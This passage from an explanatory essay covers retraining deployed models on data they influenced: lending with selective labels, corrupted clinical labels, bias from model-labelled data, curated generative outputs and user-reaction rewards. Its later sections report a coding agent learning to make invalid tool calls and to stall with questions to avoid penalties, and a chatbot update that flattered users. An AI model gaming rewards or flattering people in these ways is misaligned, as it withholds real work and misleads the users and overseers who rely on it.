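|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 70% | 62% | 100% |
| Copy of the handler | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Better candidate | 95% | 77% | 86% |

The copy scores 23 points higher than the better candidate when both are tested against all the handler's decisions, although it is 15 points less accurate. This test counts an error whenever the better candidate corrects the handler. Testing on only the accepted outputs ranks the models even less accurately, because the present model matches all of those outputs by definition. A manager who relied on that second test would reject only the most accurate model.

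The office can choose between the two candidates by finding out which is right on the 23 claims in every 100 where they disagree. The better candidate is right on 19 and the copy on 4.

### When each model decides which labels the next one gets

A lender that follows its model's decisions automatically has a more serious problem, because each version determines which applicants can supply labels for the next. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly repeated retraining can then go wrong. ("Performative" predictions are ones that change the population they describe.)

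Their example has two kinds of applicant, coded x = −1 and x = 1. Nine in ten are of the x = −1 kind, and everyone would repay. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, which can lie anywhere from 0 to a maximum B. It estimates the chance of repayment as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θx))

and the lender accepts anyone whose estimate is at least 50 per cent. When θ is 0, everyone gets an estimate of 50 per cent. Raising θ improves the estimate for x = 1 and worsens it for x = −1. Since most applicants are of the x = −1 kind, a lender who knew every outcome would set θ to 0.

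A lender that starts with any θ above 0 accepts only the x = 1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining on their records pushes θ up to its maximum, B. If B is 5, the model gives these applicants a 99.3 per cent chance of repaying and everyone else a 0.7 per cent chance. The lender keeps refusing nine-tenths of its applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and no later round of data can reveal this.

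The example is deliberately extreme, because a model with one adjustable number can favour one kind of applicant only by disadvantaging the other. But nobody in the example reacts to the model, so missing labels alone can cause the failure.

### Training for the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the applications of rejected people, which the lender does have. For each rejected applicant, the lender sets a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the chance of repayment. Write ℓ₁ for the loss (the penalty that training assigns to a prediction) if the applicant would repay, and ℓ₀ if not. If the true chance of repayment is α, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + α(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀). This is a straight line in α, so its highest value must be at l or u. A smooth formula, which is easier to minimise, stays above both:

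worst-case loss = ℓ₀ + log[e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀))]

The lender uses this loss for rejected applicants and the ordinary loss for accepted ones, whose repayments it can see. In the two-point example, a lender who knew nothing about the rejected applicants would set l to 0 and u to 1. Minimising the total loss then gives a θ of about 0.1, close to the correct value of 0 and far from 5. Narrower bounds provide more information. For a rejected applicant whose chance lies between 10 and 30 per cent, the formula alone gives a prediction of about 21 per cent.

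The method comes with a guarantee. If the lender could see every outcome and the population didn't react too strongly, repeated retraining would converge on a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population it produces. Let η, which is below 1, be the factor by which each such round would shrink the distance to the stable model. Let κ be the largest gap that the missing labels can open in one round. The worst-case method eventually stays within

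κ ÷ (1 − η)

of the stable model. With η = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, that distance is 0.2. The proven limit on κ grows with the share of applicants rejected and the width of their bounds, so bounds 10 points wide give a limit ten times tighter than bounds 100 points wide. The guarantee doesn't promise that the model will stop changing, or that the stable model is the best one available.

The lender can narrow the bounds by using data on past borrowers who resemble the rejected applicant. Suppose those borrowers repay 80 per cent of the time, and the lender believes that, given how much the applicant differs from them, the applicant's chance of repaying is within 15 percentage points of theirs. The bounds are then 65 and 95 per cent.

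Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on American credit-score data, with a lender receiving 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. After each round, the scores of people likely to repay rose and those of people unlikely to repay fell. Training also penalised differences between the average scores of Black and white applicants. By the end, the bounds for rejected applicants averaged about 16 and 24 per cent. The method's loss closely matched that of a lender who saw every outcome, and the method ended nearer the stable model than any other method tested.

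Adding accepted applicants from earlier rounds hardly helped the ordinary approach. A version of the weighting method that also predicts missing outcomes failed completely, probably because it needs every applicant to have some chance of acceptance. When scores reacted more strongly to the model, another competing method that repeatedly fills in missing labels with its own predictions also matched the loss of the lender who saw everything. In those runs, the worst-case method's only advantage was that it ended closer to the stable model.

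The method's weak point is its assumption about how quickly repayment can change between similar people, which can't be established from records of accepted applicants. The researchers tried values up to 50 per cent too high or too low, and the loss barely changed. When they estimated the value by accepting 2,000 applicants at random, the estimate was nearly twice the true figure, but the loss rose by only 0.001. However, repayment varied smoothly with credit score in this simulation. A real lender whose applicants differ in ways the score doesn't capture could set bounds that exclude the truth, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

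### When people act on a model's mistakes

Earlier work on feedback loops focused on errors that people believe. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts an intensive-care patient's death. If doctors believe the prediction and replace treatment with palliative care, the patient may die, and the record will show a correct prediction.

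They simulated this with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays, in which roughly a tenth of patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the patient's label to "died" with a probability that represented the doctors' trust in the model. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model wrongly flags 20 per cent of the survivors. If doctors trust the model completely, those 180 survivors are recorded as deaths, and the next model is trained on 280 recorded deaths instead of 100.

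With each update, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of survivors. Its AUC stayed stable because it still ranked patients in much the same order, even as its estimates became less reliable. A model updated every year did much better without the feedback loop than one trained on the earliest records and never updated, but it did worse than that model when the loop was present.

Training only on the newest records made the damage worse. Keeping the original records slowed the damage because they captured decisions doctors had made before the model arrived. The damage was also slower when doctors followed the model only some of the time. Doctors' distrust of the model can therefore protect the labels, even though it also leads them to override good advice.

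Ordinary monitoring may miss the damage. Adam, Chang and colleagues point out in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a model can look stable or even better when judged by the labels it has corrupted. A silent trial, which runs the model without showing anyone its outputs, can't detect the problem either, because predictions nobody sees don't change patients' care. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the recorded errors shrink to zero because the data have come to match the predictions.

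The 2022 simulations also suggest that the initial threshold matters. A model set to maximise its F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, wrongly flagged 19 per cent of survivors. Accepting a slightly lower F1 score cut this to 9 per cent, and later versions of the model then performed better on average. Simpler models also degraded less when false alarms were common, because they were less able to fit the corrupted labels. The simulations assume the worst case, in which every false alarm becomes a recorded death, and most hospitals are far from that.

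Evidence from a working system suggests a smaller effect. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at a Toronto hospital about deteriorating patients since 2020. The concern was that warnings that helped prevent deterioration would be recorded as false alarms. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts, then used the results to simulate retraining. Any single retraining lowered AUC by less than 2 per cent, but the losses added up over time.

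Removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate reduced the damage in some of their simulations. But this is risky because it deletes genuine false alarms along with cases of prevented harm. In the earlier hospital example, half of the alerts were correct, though only a fifth appeared correct in the raw data. After the removal, every remaining patient with an alert has deteriorated, so every alert appears correct. Where it is safe, hiding a random share of alerts would provide better labels.

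Another model can cause the same kind of damage. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a simulation of a model that predicts deaths. The model lost 8 to 15 per cent of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after the hospital began using a different model for kidney injury, because doctors acting on the kidney warnings had changed which patients died. An organisation that logs only the model it plans to retrain could not trace this effect.

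### Model outputs that pass for human labels

A feedback loop can also occur without the model changing any outcome, if its outputs enter the training data as though people had written them. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) illustrates this with photographs of healthcare workers. Two-thirds are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model trained to maximise accuracy labels everyone a nurse. Suppose a dataset starts with 300 photographs, then gains 100 labelled by people and 100 labelled by the model. The share labelled "nurse" rises from 67 to 73 per cent, although the proportion of nurses in the photographs hasn't changed.

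A model that labelled a random two-thirds of the photographs "nurse" would preserve the mix, but it would be right on 56 per cent of them instead of 67. The office may therefore have to choose between the most accurate labels for individual cases and a set of labels that reflects the population.

Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such bias can grow. If each round adds m human labels and k model labels, and training adds at most δ to whatever bias the data already contain, then

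total added bias ≤ δ × (m + k) ÷ m

The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ with nine model labels for every human one. In the experiments, gender bias grew in a system that describes who is doing what in a picture. Language models also produced more toxic and repetitive text, though the effect was weaker when they sampled text in proportion to its probability.

In a claims log, m is hard to count because an output that a handler accepted without checking looks like a human label but is really the model's. A handler who decides from the file before opening the output supplies a real human label. Doing the task by hand wastes time and distorts the usage figures, but it produces some of the best data for retraining, provided the log records that the work was done by hand.

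### Training on the drafts that people pick

When a model writes letters or draws pictures, a user often chooses among several versions, and developers may train on the choices. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images for each request, and a public dataset collects the ones that users enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed where this leads. They assume that a user who sees K versions picks version x with probability

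e^(r(x)) ÷ (sum of e^r over all K versions)

where r measures how much users like a version. They prove that if each new model trains only on the picks, the average appeal of its outputs rises towards the maximum and the variation in appeal disappears.

A mild preference is enough. Suppose the claims office's model writes friendly and plain letters in equal numbers, and handlers who see one of each pick the friendly letter two times in three. The model offers two drafts at a time, and the office trains each new version on the picks alone. If f is the current share of friendly letters, the next share is

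f² + 2f(1 − f) × 2/3

The share rises from 50 to 58 per cent after one round, 86 per cent after five and 98 per cent after ten. Handlers would still choose the plain letter a third of the time if offered both styles, but the model has almost stopped producing it. If half of each training set consists of the original letters, evenly split between the styles, the share settles at 58 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues also prove that mixing in real data keeps the retrained model close to the original.

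Handlers' tastes may change as they read more of the model's letters. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add this to the theory in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. They assume that users' preferences move part of the way towards the model's output after each round. If the model is trained only on users' picks, an output with a large enough early lead in both the model and users' preferences eventually replaces all others. Which output wins can depend on the starting point. With enough fixed reference data added to the training data, the final mix of outputs is the same from any starting point.

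Both papers represent users with a formula, so they are better evidence of the direction of such loops than of their speed. But they imply that a rising acceptance rate doesn't prove that an office's letters suit customers better, since its handlers may have grown used to the letters.

### Rewards based on users' reactions

Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to its work. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model. It then tests whether the new version has become much worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good. As with Tab, the short cycle keeps the training data close to what the version being trained would produce.

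When Cursor compared versions among users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent and response times by 10.3 per cent. If Cursor assigned users to the versions at random, a general change in their habits can't explain the gains. But edits whose faults were harder to notice would also stay in the code longer and attract fewer complaints.

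Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during training. One was to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. The agent has to call tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose success gives a reward of 1 and failure gives −1. Attempting a task with a chance p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1, while a discarded example counts as 0, so an invalid call gives a higher expected reward whenever p is below one-half. Cursor fixed this by keeping invalid calls as negative examples. If they also get −1, an invalid call can never do better than attempting the task.

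The other problem came from a reward based partly on the edits the model wrote. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because code it hadn't written couldn't earn a penalty. Cursor wants the agent to ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward pushed it back towards writing code. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward. Tab learned to withhold suggestions for a similar reason, but Cursor wanted that result.

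Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such failures easier to find. A model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, but users with work to do are less forgiving, so each attempt to cheat "essentially becomes a bug report". This seems partly right, since a programmer who asks for code and gets only questions will soon complain.

But users can report only what they notice. In the emissions experiment, participants failed to correct most of the errors that took specialist knowledge to spot. Composer also usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit whose fault surfaces three weeks later has already counted as a success in many rounds of training. And the company's case depends on the reward capturing what users want, which the two failures put in doubt.

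OpenAI had a more public failure in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The company thinks user feedback probably amplified the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, so the account doesn't establish how much of the flattery came from the clicks.

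The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who appeared to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. Because this test relied partly on the same kind of reaction that had trained the model, it was likely to reward the same fault. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway. It has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when user tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that users come to regret, but not with errors they never discover.

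### Checks before release

An organisation needs a test set that neither the workers nor the model helped select. For the claims office, this means a random sample of claims with investigators' findings, including claims that handlers paid. The engineers must keep every copy of these claims out of the training data. They should also regularly replace some of the sample, because a company that tests several versions a day on the same cases will eventually release one that passed by luck.

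The test should check for faults the training data might encourage. In the office, one part could contain claims where handlers wrongly overrode the old model, and another could contain claims that both the handlers and the model got wrong. An average over all claims could hide a serious decline in performance on either group.

Before training begins, engineers should list every rule that removes records from the log and check whether the model can affect which records each rule removes. Overrides, failed runs and invalid tool calls should stay in the data as negative examples when they record a real failure. An override that an investigator has found to be mistaken should instead count in the model's favour. A rise in the share of records a rule removes is a useful warning sign. If a rule discarded 2 per cent of the old version's runs and discards 9 per cent of the new version's, the new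 version may have learned to trigger it.

Engineers should also limit each user's influence on the training data. Suppose 99 handlers supply 100 records each, and one handler with a usage target supplies 2,000. That handler accounts for 17 per cent of the data. Capping everyone at 200 records reduces the share to 2 per cent. The engineers should remove repeated runs of the same claim before applying the cap, so that it doesn't discard useful records while keeping duplicates.

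A cap also makes deliberate manipulation harder, because an attacker needs more accounts. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated users who chose images to push a model away from other people's preferences. Adding a limited amount of real data was not enough to prevent this. But a cap reduces the influence of the heaviest users, who may also be the most experienced. It also doesn't correct for preferences that most users share, such as a liking for flattery.

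The last check is to compare the retrained model with the current one on the same audited claims. Suppose they give different answers on 150 of 1,000 claims, and the new model is right on 90 of those and the old one on 60. The new model is 3 points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points. Testing each model on a separate sample of 1,000 would widen the margin to about 4 points, too wide for the office to tell whether the improvement was real. The office should compare false alarms and calibration as well as AUC, because AUC stayed stable in the 2020 simulations by Adam and colleagues while their model deteriorated.

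Keeping the old model can also be risky. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) warn that clinical models can become much less accurate as patients and their surroundings change. But in every simulated scenario that ACP Internist describes, models trained on post-deployment data did worse than the original. The researchers who ran the simulation advise developers to simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it there, to see whether small losses are likely to accumulate.

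The engineers can train two versions of a third model to help separate the benefit of newer cases from the harm done by workers' labels. Both versions would use the same random sample of recent claims, one with investigators' labels and the other with the handlers' decisions as labels. If the version with investigators' labels is clearly better on the audited test set, the office should pay for more investigations before it retrains on the rest of the log.
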